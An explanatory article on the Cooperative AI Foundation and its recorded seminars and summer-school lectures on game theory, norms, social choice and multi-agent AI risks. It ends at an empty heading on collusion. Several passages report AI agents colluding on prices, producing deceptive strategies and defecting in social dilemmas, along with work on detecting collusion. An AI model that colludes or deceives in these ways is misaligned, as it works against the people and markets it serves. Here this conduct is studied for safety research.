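# The Cooperative AI Foundation's recorded seminars and summer school lectures

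## What the foundation records, and who speaks

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a British charity that funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, and teaches the subject to newcomers. It held a series of online seminars in the first half of 2022 and started a second series in June 2025. Since 2023 it has also run a yearly summer school for students and early-career researchers. It posts recordings of both the seminars and the summer school on its YouTube channel.

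The talks are about cooperative AI, which is research on helping AI systems cooperate with each other and with people, and on using AI to help people cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation divides the field similarly on the first page of its online course, *What is Cooperative AI?*, into addressing the risks that arise when advanced AI systems interact and using such systems to improve cooperation among humans. The field's goal is called "cooperative intelligence", a term the foundation has not fully defined. In its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, the term means "methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation". On its website, the foundation instead describes cooperative intelligence as a set of skills, and adds that defining them fully will take more research.

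### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, an example from game theory, shows why cooperation is hard enough to need a research field. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each run a fishing fleet on the same lake. Each can cooperate by limiting its catch or "defect" by overfishing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
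| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by overfishing. If B overfishes, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by overfishing. So A does better by overfishing, whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both overfish and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

This table illustrates most of the vocabulary the lecturers use. A and B are agents, meaning people or AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. They are in a mixed-motive setting because their interests partly agree (both prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1) and partly conflict (each would like to be the one with 5). It is also a social dilemma, a mixed-motive setting in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Mutual overfishing is an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no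 agent gains by changing its own alone. If A alone held back, it would fall from 1 to 0. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. But 3, 3 is not an equilibrium, so even if the two fleets reached it, each would have a reason to go back to overfishing.

Both systems here are working properly, and each may be serving its owner perfectly. This is why the foundation's course expects students to be able to explain why alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, may not be enough once there are several such systems.

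Some skills that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. An agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat, and understanding others well makes it easier to deceive them. The foundation therefore says it wants "differential progress", meaning research that advances broadly beneficial abilities more than those equally useful for harm. One of the 2022 seminars dealt with this idea.

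### Money and trustees

The foundation announced itself on 4 May 2021 in a commentary in the journal *Nature*. It had a pledge of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, which it described on its early website as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The funder later became Polaris, according to *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic projects. The foundation now credits the same $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures, so all three names seem to refer to one funder.

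Polaris provided £1,948,409 of the £1,970,726 that the foundation took in during 2023, or 99 per cent, according to the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*. The foundation has since found partners for at least some of its work. In June 2026 it announced on its *Blog* a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency.

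Five founding trustees still led the charity at the end of 2023: Allan Dafoe (chair), Dario Amodei, Ruairí Donnelly, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, resigned in March 2025. Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, became chair in May, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, joined the board the same day. In June Donnelly left and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at the foundation's main funder, Macroscopic Ventures, joined. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind joined in October. A managing director and a research director, Lewis Hammond, jointly ran the foundation day to day until it hired its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute, to start in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

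### Two runs of seminars

The first run of seminars, "New Directions in Cooperative AI", had at least six talks between January and May 2022. The foundation wanted them to set research agendas. On its *Seminars* page, it invites prospective speakers to submit a proposal of up to two pages for a line of work that many researchers could pursue and the foundation could support. It offers $5,000 to those it selects.

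Several of the speakers in the 2022 talks disagreed about where to begin. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke and Oxford, opened *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) on 20 January by proposing that AI agents may cooperate better if they do not resemble people. Four weeks later, in *How to Measure and Train the Social-Cognitive Capacities, Representations, and Motivations* (2022), Joel Leibo of DeepMind instead wanted to reverse-engineer human cooperation and build its ingredients into machines. Clifton and Sammy Martin spoke on 10 March. On 22 April Edward Hughes, also of DeepMind, recommended cultural evolution as a route to cooperative machines in a *New Directions in Cooperative AI* talk.

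On 6 May, Hadfield argued in *The Foundations of Cooperative Intelligence* (2022) that cooperation comes before individual intelligence in humans, and objected to treating it as something added on top. Wolfram Barfuss, a physicist by training, closed the run on 19 May with *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (2022), in which he argued for bringing in complex systems theory. Many of the talks had two discussants, often from other disciplines or institutions, though Hadfield's were Conitzer and Hughes, who had both spoken earlier.

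The second run, "Updates in Cooperative AI", began after a three-year gap, on 26 June 2025, with *Exploring Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The trustees had listed more online seminars among their plans in the 2023 accounts. The foundation advertised contributions from Hammond, Hadfield and Jakob Foerster of Oxford, but Hadfield and Michael Dennis of Google DeepMind are on the speaker list in the same announcement.

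The foundation planned to hold these seminars monthly and has come close. Its list of 29 October 2026 had fifteen since the restart, the last of them due on 5 November. Only some of them belong to "Updates". *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2026) counts a talk on 29 July 2026 by Fernando Santos of the University of Amsterdam as the ninth in that series. The PhD students whom the foundation supports as fellows have had a separate series, *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), since March 2026. On 10 September 2026 the foundation and the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI jointly held a panel on governance, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

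### Four summer schools

The school has moved between Britain and North America. The foundation reported around 50 participants in 2023 and 46 in 2024 in its annual accounts, and published the later figures in *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) and *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026). The last column of the table shows how many of the main speakers have ever been trustees, staff or advisers of the foundation.

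| Dates | Place | Participants | Main speakers | With a role at the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 July 2023 | London | around 50 | Noam Brown, Vincent Conitzer, Yali Du, Jakob Foerster, Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Joel Leibo, Nisarg Shah | 6 of 8 |
| 19–23 June 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | 46 | Noam Brown, Michael Dennis, Fei Fang, Gillian Hadfield, Joseph Halpern, Edward Hughes, Nisarg Shah | 3 of 7 |
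| 9–13 July 2025 | Marlow, near London | over 65 | Zarinah Agnew, Nora Ammann, Vincent Conitzer, Lewis Hammond, Kate Larson, Ariel Procaccia, Christian Schroeder de Witt, Audrey Tang, Cecilia Tilli, Eugene Vinitsky, Michael Wellman | 5 of 11 |
| 3–7 August 2026 | Victoria College, Toronto | 45 | Lewis Hammond, Zhijing Jin, Noam Kolt, Marc Lanctot, Caspar Oesterheld, Nisarg Shah, Tan Zhi-Xuan | 1 of 7 |

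Some of the dates on the programmes are wrong because the foundation reused its web page from year to year. The 2023, 2025 and 2026 versions still show June dates from the Santa Cruz event.

Judging by the lecturers' fields, the 2023 school focused heavily on games and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. Brown had co-created Libratus and Pluribus, the first programs to beat top humans at two forms of no-limit poker. Du, Foerster, Jaques and Leibo all worked on learning agents, according to their biographies in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2023 programme.

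By 2025 the talks covered a much wider range of topics. Tang and Procaccia spoke on democratic deliberation, Schroeder de Witt on the security of systems with many agents, and Ammann on the risk that people gradually lose their place in decision-making. In Toronto a year later, Kolt lectured on law and Jin on cooperation among language-model agents, which are language models set up to take actions as well as answer questions.

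The seminars also shifted toward language models. Santos examined the norms of reciprocity that language models reveal. In April 2026 Sahar Abdelnabi presented a framework for detecting collusion among agents. NataliaFA (2026), a member of the foundation's staff, announced the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum. The foundation's research contests made the same shift, from multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2023 to language-model agents in text-based worlds in 2024.

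The foundation still records talks on the older subjects, including reinforcement learning. Conitzer and Larson taught game theory in Marlow, and Lanctot taught methods for strategic play in Toronto. In May 2026 Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town gave a seminar on a new benchmark made from Melting Pot, the set of test scenarios that Leibo presented in 2022.

### Speakers from inside the foundation

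The clearest overlap is Hadfield, who has been a trustee since 2021 and chair since 2025, and who gave seminars in both runs and a lecture in Santa Cruz. Tang spoke in Marlow two months after joining the board. Clifton gave a seminar in 2022 and was on the 2023 school's programme, well before becoming a trustee. Among the staff, Hammond has been on the programme of at least three of the four schools and on the September 2026 panel, and Tilli lectured in 2025 while an associate director. All seven advisers on the foundation's website have lectured too: Brown, Conitzer, Foerster, Hughes, Jaques, Larson and Leibo.

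Conitzer was already an adviser in January 2022, but the trustees wrote in the 2023 accounts that some leading researchers would take on official advisory roles only in 2024. So at least part of the overlap probably arose because the foundation recruited people who had already taught for it. The field is also small, and excluding everyone with a tie to its main charity would have ruled out many of the obvious teachers.

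In 2026 Hammond was the only main speaker with such a role, so the school has lately drawn much more on outsiders. Hammond's subjects that year included which research to prioritise, and viewers of that lecture may want to bear in mind that Hammond helps run an organisation that gives grants in the field.

### The recordings

The summer school takes place in person only, so people elsewhere can follow it only on YouTube. Each lecture seems to have its own video. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, lists Hadfield's 2024 lecture, *Normative Intelligence*, as a single item on the foundation's channel. It also lists a 55-minute lecture from the same school, *Computational Social Choice and AI Value Learning*, by Rachel Freedman, then a PhD student at Berkeley. The foundation's *Summer School 2024* (2024) page does not include Freedman among the speakers, so searching the channel may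 turn up lectures that the programmes omit.

The foundation has used the recordings to prepare people for later schools. It referred applicants for 2024 to the 2023 lectures and promised that the 2024 school would cover new topics, with the foundation's online course giving everyone the same background. The Toronto recordings were online by 2 September 2026, less than four weeks after the school ended.

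## Lectures on game theory, norms and collective decisions

### Programs that read each other's code

In the January 2022 seminar, Vincent Conitzer argued for AI agents that do not resemble people, because they might have ways out of the prisoner's dilemma that people lack. Designers often overlook such agents because they tend to model AI on themselves, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract. Conitzer returned to the theme in Marlow in 2025. A lecture given between these two talks is listed on Class Central as *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, which is also the title of a paper by Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld that works out the idea in detail.

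In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3 units, and a dollar spent on the other town at nothing. If both clean up their towns, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because it also benefits from the other's gift. But a fund that cleans up its town while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000, so both funds end up cleaning up their own towns.

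Now suppose each fund hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other program's source code before acting. The funds are then playing a new game, in which each fund chooses a program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player gains by replacing only its own program.

The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is identical to itself, cooperates if so and defects if not. If both fishing fleets from the previous section submit this program, both hold back and each gets 3. If A instead submits a program that always overfishes, B's program finds that the two texts differ and overfishes too, so A gets 1. If A submits a different program that holds back, B's program still overfishes and A gets 0. A can no longer get the 5 that made overfishing tempting, because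 B now holds back only when A's program is an exact copy of its own.

The arrangement is fragile because it requires an exact copy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to one copy. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the two programs now defect against each other. Real agents would differ by much more than a comment. Two funds with different causes, for example, would probably need different code from the start.

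Researchers have proposed several sturdier programs, including one that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two of these meet, the reasoning looks circular, because each has to prove that the other will find a proof. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since written the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

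In Oesterheld's alternative, the program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating outright. This ends the chain of simulations, which would otherwise never finish, and each program in the chain then copies the cooperation. A fleet that always overfished against this program would get 5 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.04 instead of 3. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that equilibria of a related kind remain equilibria after any edit that leaves a program's output against the others unchanged. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), programs can cooperate with others that are merely similar.

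*AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, a set of slides by Conitzer with the same title as the 2022 seminar, describes another method, which doesn't need matching programs. Two players take turns adding the public line "with probability 40%, cooperate" to their programs. In this version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 3. If the second player refuses to add a line, the first cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, and the second gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If both keep adding lines, each gets close to 2, so neither has a reason to stop.

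The main weakness of program equilibrium is that it relies on clever programmers. The theory shows that good programs exist, but not that an agent would learn to become one. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to end up there. Language models can now write the programs themselves, but *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that they produced deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

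The theory also assumes that each side can see all of the other's code, which companies may well refuse to allow. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in an evolutionary model where successful programs spread, so seeing part of the other side's code may still be useful.

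### Safe Pareto improvements

When a game has several equilibria, the players need some way to settle on one. This equilibrium selection problem is especially hard when each player prefers a different equilibrium. Oesterheld, now at Redwood Research, lectured on it in Toronto in 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's recap, Oesterheld recommended work on how well language models reason about questions such as fair bargaining, and on interventions that help no matter which equilibrium the agents would have chosen.

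Such an intervention is called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played. The idea grew out of "surrogate goals", which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, explain it with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and an oil-rich desert between them. Each country can demand the desert or yield it, and can do either with or without an army. The payoffs below come from the paper's full draft of December 2021. (The shorter conference version sets war at −5 each, which spoils the argument slightly, because an army is then no longer strictly better in every case.)

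| | B demands, army | B yields, army | B demands, no army | B yields, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A yields, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other does. That leaves the four cells at the top left. In one equilibrium Aliceland demands and Bobbesia yields, and in another the roles are reversed. If each country holds out for the equilibrium it prefers, they go to war and get −3 each.

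Both countries leave the decision to expert delegates, and neither knows what the delegates will do. The countries could agree in advance that both will yield, which gives each a payoff of 1, but a country that expects to get 2 would refuse.

Instead, they tell their delegates to choose only between the two options without an army, and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war, −3 each. The delegates now face the same four pairs of payoffs as before, under different names. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and the countries actually get 1 each instead of −3. The other outcomes don't change. For example, if Bobbesia's delegate would have yielded, it still yields, and the payoffs are still 2 and 0.

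The size of the gain depends on how likely war was. The game also has an equilibrium in which each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then breaks out with probability 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries can see that they should sign without calculating how likely war was or agreeing on it.

Each country's instruction has to depend on the other country giving the same one. Otherwise Aliceland could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5.

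The argument also depends on how the delegates behave. They must ignore any option that is always worse than another, and removing such options must not change how they play. They must play games with the same structure the same way, whatever the options are called. They must also follow their instructions faithfully, even an instruction to dread an outcome that does their country no harm.

The assumption about games with the same structure seems most open to doubt. If the absence of armies made Bobbesia's delegate bolder, it might demand the desert where it would otherwise have yielded. Aliceland would then get 1 instead of 2, and the improvement would no longer be safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer say only that one should "arguably" expect the two games to go the same way.

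In practice, Bobbesia also has to be sure that Aliceland's delegate is acting on the made-up payoffs, which could mean inspecting its reasoning. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a PhD student at the University of Texas at Austin, works on versions that avoid this, and presented the research in March 2026 in the Cooperative AI Foundation seminar *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses only promises that an outsider can check afterwards by watching what the players do.

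The example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting ice. Each country will claim the disputed stretch, either by announcing its claim or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each loses 10.

Before anyone acts, each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips together. The slips are not binding in themselves, but the countries have promised to hold a particular lottery over real actions for each combination of slips. Some of these lotteries use claims to the whole seaway, which are worth 8 to one country and −1 to the other. If one slip says "navy" and the other "announcement", a two-to-one lottery between such claims gives the countries an average of 5 and 2, instead of 5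 and 0.

Every original payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so 5 stays at 5, 2 rises to 3.2 and −10 rises to −4. The 2025 workshop paper lists −5.5 instead of −4, which does not fit its own formula. An even lottery between two announcements and two navies also gives −4. The game with slips has the same structure as the original and its payoffs are never lower, so the countries can play it themselves, without delegates and without telling each other what they would have done.

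*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds side payments, the deliberate destruction of value, and bets with outsiders. A bet could work in a game of Chicken where two daring drivers lose 9 each and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The drivers promise never to crash in reality, whatever their slips show. They also sell an outsider a contract that pays 24, the amount they save by not crashing, if both slips are marked "dare". An outsider who puts the chance of that at 1 in 36 should pay up to two-thirds of a unit for the contract, and the drivers keep the money in every case.

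The same paper tests the methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Payments or destroyed value allow improvements much more often than the earlier methods do, and payments help most.

But a game may have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. This is the equilibrium selection problem again, with less at stake because every option is better than the default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments tend to make this bargaining harder. A player might also make an incompatible commitment before anyone proposes an improvement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* treats this as a main reason why agents might never adopt one.

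*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives a partial answer for programs that can read each other's code. It shows that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate a bad outcome. Each player is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-efficient outcome.

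### Norms and law

All this work starts from individuals with their own objectives, whereas Gillian Hadfield's May 2022 seminar started from cooperation because, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract, humans would not exist without their evolved capacity to cooperate in groups. In this account, human intelligence centres on the ability to read and help maintain the "normative environment", the rules that keep a group stable and its behaviour coordinated.

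In the lake example, suppose that the people around the lake fine any fleet 3 units for overfishing. If B holds back, A now gets 2 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If B overfishes, A gets −2 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. So A holds back either way, and the dilemma is gone. But somebody has to notice the overfishing and make the effort to collect the fine, and a newcomer has to work out that the rule exists. Standard game theory would include the fine in the payoffs and take these abilities for granted, whereas Hadfield wants research on cooperative AI to start with them.

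The trust game, a well-known experiment, shows how much Hadfield's and Conitzer's views differ. The first player can give the second $10, which is tripled, and the second can return any part of the $30. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a first player who expected this would give nothing. People generally do give and return money. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that this may be partly because people feel that keeping it all is wrong, which is close to Hadfield's explanation. For AI agents, they suggest another approach, in which the first agent simulates the second before paying. The second cannot tell whether it is the simulation, so it might return money in case it is.

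Hadfield and Conitzer disagree about how far AI should copy people. Conitzer asks in his slides whether giving agents prosocial inclinations would be a "genuine solution" or "wishful thinking". Hadfield's argument for norms draws on human evolution, which is its weakest point when applied to machines. AI systems did not evolve in groups that had to cooperate or die, so they may not need the abilities that humans needed.

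They agree about much else. Two years after Hadfield's seminar, Conitzer told a conference that Hadfield had just "made many of these points" (Conitzer 2024, *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*). The approaches could also work together, since a shared norm can settle which agreement to make and reading code lets agents hold each other to it. Hadfield has continued to speak on the subject, in the *Normative Intelligence* lecture in Santa Cruz and in talks elsewhere, including one in October 2025 on what AI research can learn from how humans align with each other (Hadfield, *Talks & Lectures*).

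Noam Kolt's 2026 lecture in Toronto was about legal alignment, which means using legal methods and principles to align AI systems, and designing the systems to follow the law. Kolt also pointed out that AI agents already use and produce law, and asked why increasingly powerful systems would obey it. The same question applies to Hadfield's norms, because a fine of 3 has no effect on a fleet that can refuse to pay it.

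### Statements that divided groups can accept

Participants at the 2025 summer school disagreed about whether AI systems will need explicit rules about when to cooperate. The organisers learned this through Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. Audrey Tang spoke at the same school, with Zarinah Agnew of the Collective Intelligence Project, about using online deliberation to make policy. One of their examples was a way to fight fake adverts without censorship, by slowing connections to the servers that host them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's recap, the idea came from a representative online deliberation.

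On platforms like this, people can only support proposals that someone has written. Ariel Procaccia's lecture in Marlow and Nisarg Shah's in Toronto were both about having language models write new ones. Procaccia's approach, generative social choice, combines language models with social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and other collective decisions.

Sara Fish, Procaccia and colleagues set out a procedure for choosing statements that represent a group's views in their 2023 paper *Generative Social Choice*. Suppose 100 people explain their views in their own words, and the organisers want five statements to represent them. Each statement should then represent 20 people. A language model looks for the statement that some group of 20 would like best, judging each group by its least satisfied member. The organisers assign the statement to those 20, set them aside, and repeat the search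 among the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

This guarantees a kind of fairness to any group of 20, including one that nobody has identified in advance. If everyone rates statements from 1 to 5, no 20 people can each receive a statement they would rate below 4 when there is another statement they would all rate 4 or higher. Suppose there were such a group. When the first of its members received a statement, all 20 were still waiting, so the procedure could have picked the one they all liked. It must have picked a statement that did at least as well, which means that everyone who received it would rate it 4 or higher. This contradicts the assumption that the group's first member would rate it below 4.

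The researchers tried the method with GPT-4 on a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements. A 2025 follow-up by Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia used GPT-4o on opinions about improving a city and on reviews of medicines. It also limited the total length of the statements and proved guarantees that hold even when the model's answers are only approximately right.

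That last result matters because the original guarantee assumes that the model correctly predicts how much each person would like a statement they haven't seen. If its predictions are systematically wrong for some group, for instance because the group's members write little or write unusually, that group can lose its representation without anyone noticing, even when the average score is high.

Representing a divided group is also different from bringing it together, because five statements can reflect five camps perfectly and leave them just as far apart. Shah's lecture was more about bridging, or finding proposals that appeal across camps, and covered using language models to write compromises that nobody had suggested. A statement that everyone can accept may be nobody's favourite, so the two aims can conflict.

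The online seminars have also covered AI and democracy. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's list, Manon Revel of Google DeepMind spoke on AI-enhanced deliberative democracy in November 2025, and Michiel Bakker of MIT spoke on automated oversight and the "democratic loop" in June 2026. Shah also suggested that AI agents with conflicting goals could use the methods to come up with options that suit all sides better than the ones they started with.

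## Lectures on how groups of AI agents behave

### Three ways for a group to fail

In a June 2025 seminar, Lewis Hammond presented *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with 44 authors, many of whom have lectured for the foundation. The report sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to act together. In the report's example, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance. They trained another on Indian conventions, under which cars pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

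Conflict means that agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for at least one of them and worse for none, as the two fleets on the overfished lake do. Collusion means that agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The report includes a case study of pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. Two stations' programs might each learn that the other matches every price cut, and both settle on high prices without anyone telling them to.

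Tests on one agent at a time can miss these problems. The American driver would pass a test on American roads and the Indian driver would pass one on Indian roads, because the problem arises only when the two are paired. Hammond and colleagues add that errors tolerable in one system can compound across a network. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

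Agents that couldn't talk to each other could still easily fail to coordinate in 2026. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of one model ten steps to collect eight balls. The copies chose simultaneously, and if they chose the same ball, neither got it. A single agent would have needed eight steps, but with randomness switched off, the pair never finished. Both copies went for the same ball, switched in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference.

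Agents did better when each was told to work out a division of labour from the scene and its own role. Across the researchers' full set of tasks, these agents had a success rate of 99.6 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents that tried to predict each other.

### Fishing from a shared lake

Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto studies how language-model agents handle conflict. According to its abstract, Jin's September 2025 seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Do LLM Agents Cooperate?*, covers two simulations, GovSim and SanctSim. Jin's lecture in Toronto a year later also dealt with why agents fail to cooperate, including the roles of mathematical reasoning, morality and deception.

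*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch. They then see each other's catches and talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A group survives if the fish last 12 months.

If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 are left and the lake fills up again. If each catches 15, only 25 are left. These double to 50, and each agent can then take at most 5 tons without shrinking the stock further. If each catches 20, the fish are gone in the first month.

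The researchers also applied the same mathematical problem to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Across the three versions, the best model, GPT-4o, survived in 53.3 per cent of runs, compared with 46.7 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 40 per cent for GPT-4-turbo. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never survived a full year.

Overuse rose by 22 per cent when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions from the four most successful models. Reminding the models what would happen if everyone took too much added about four months to the average survival time. But cooperation was fragile even in the best groups. A newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3 per cent.

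Newer models do better at the basic game. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 survived every run of the fishing version, the easiest one. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version where agents starve if they catch too little. In 72.5 per cent of runs, the fishery lasted and at least one agent survived. Several of the eight were small models, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better.

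Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The fishery then lasted in 85 per cent of runs. The share of runs in which it lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but this increase is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The laws hardly helped when the lake became too small to feed five agents. Agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it.

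Leaders can help as well. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, including Jin and Joel Leibo, added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), and survival time rose by 128.6 per cent.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examines leaders with special rights over a resource. Four agents share a similar resource for 12 rounds. A "boss" acts last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit on how much it can take. A "king" also acts last and may take everything that is left. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the resource lasted, with five runs for each entry.

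| Model | Four equals | Three workers and a boss | Three peasants and a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 survives every time in the first two columns and never in the third, while the older GPT-4o survives in all three. A model's good result among equals is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it has power over the others.

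Jin's more recent work covers a wider range of situations, including arms races. In *Multi-Agent Generative AI*, a 2026 conference talk, Jin said that leading models chose the socially beneficial action in only 62 per cent of cases. EuroSafe AI's *Research Line* puts the figure for prisoner's dilemmas at 44 per cent, and reports that describing a situation in the language of game theory makes models act more selfishly. Mediation, contracts and structured communication recovered 14 to 18 per cent of the lost welfare.

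### Paying to punish

The fishing agents in GovSim can complain about an agent that overfishes but can't fine it. SanctSim adds fines. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game from an experiment with human volunteers. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens, joins one of two groups and decides how much to put into its group's pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally among the group's members.

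If all seven agents are in one group, each token put in the pool produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it, so each agent earns most by giving nothing. In one of the two groups, members also get 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either gives another member one token or takes three away. Each agent would prefer to leave punishing to others because it uses up the punisher's own tokens.

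Human volunteers in the original experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7, and the three other ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 14.9. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave less, with averages from 5.4 tokens for OpenAI's o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest setting. The volunteers punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

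The gap is large, but the reasoning models were all early ones from a single company, and the researchers could afford only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest setting. When they varied the game's rules and wording for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the contrast between those two remained.

Later results don't show that reasoning makes models selfish. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Jin and Vincent Conitzer, found that recent models defect in one-off dilemmas with or without reasoning. In Rehm's shrinking lake, switching on extended reasoning raised the share of runs that lasted without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. But in all 11 of those runs the agents had removed members, so reasoning helped the group survive by making it smaller.

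### Collusion inside a team

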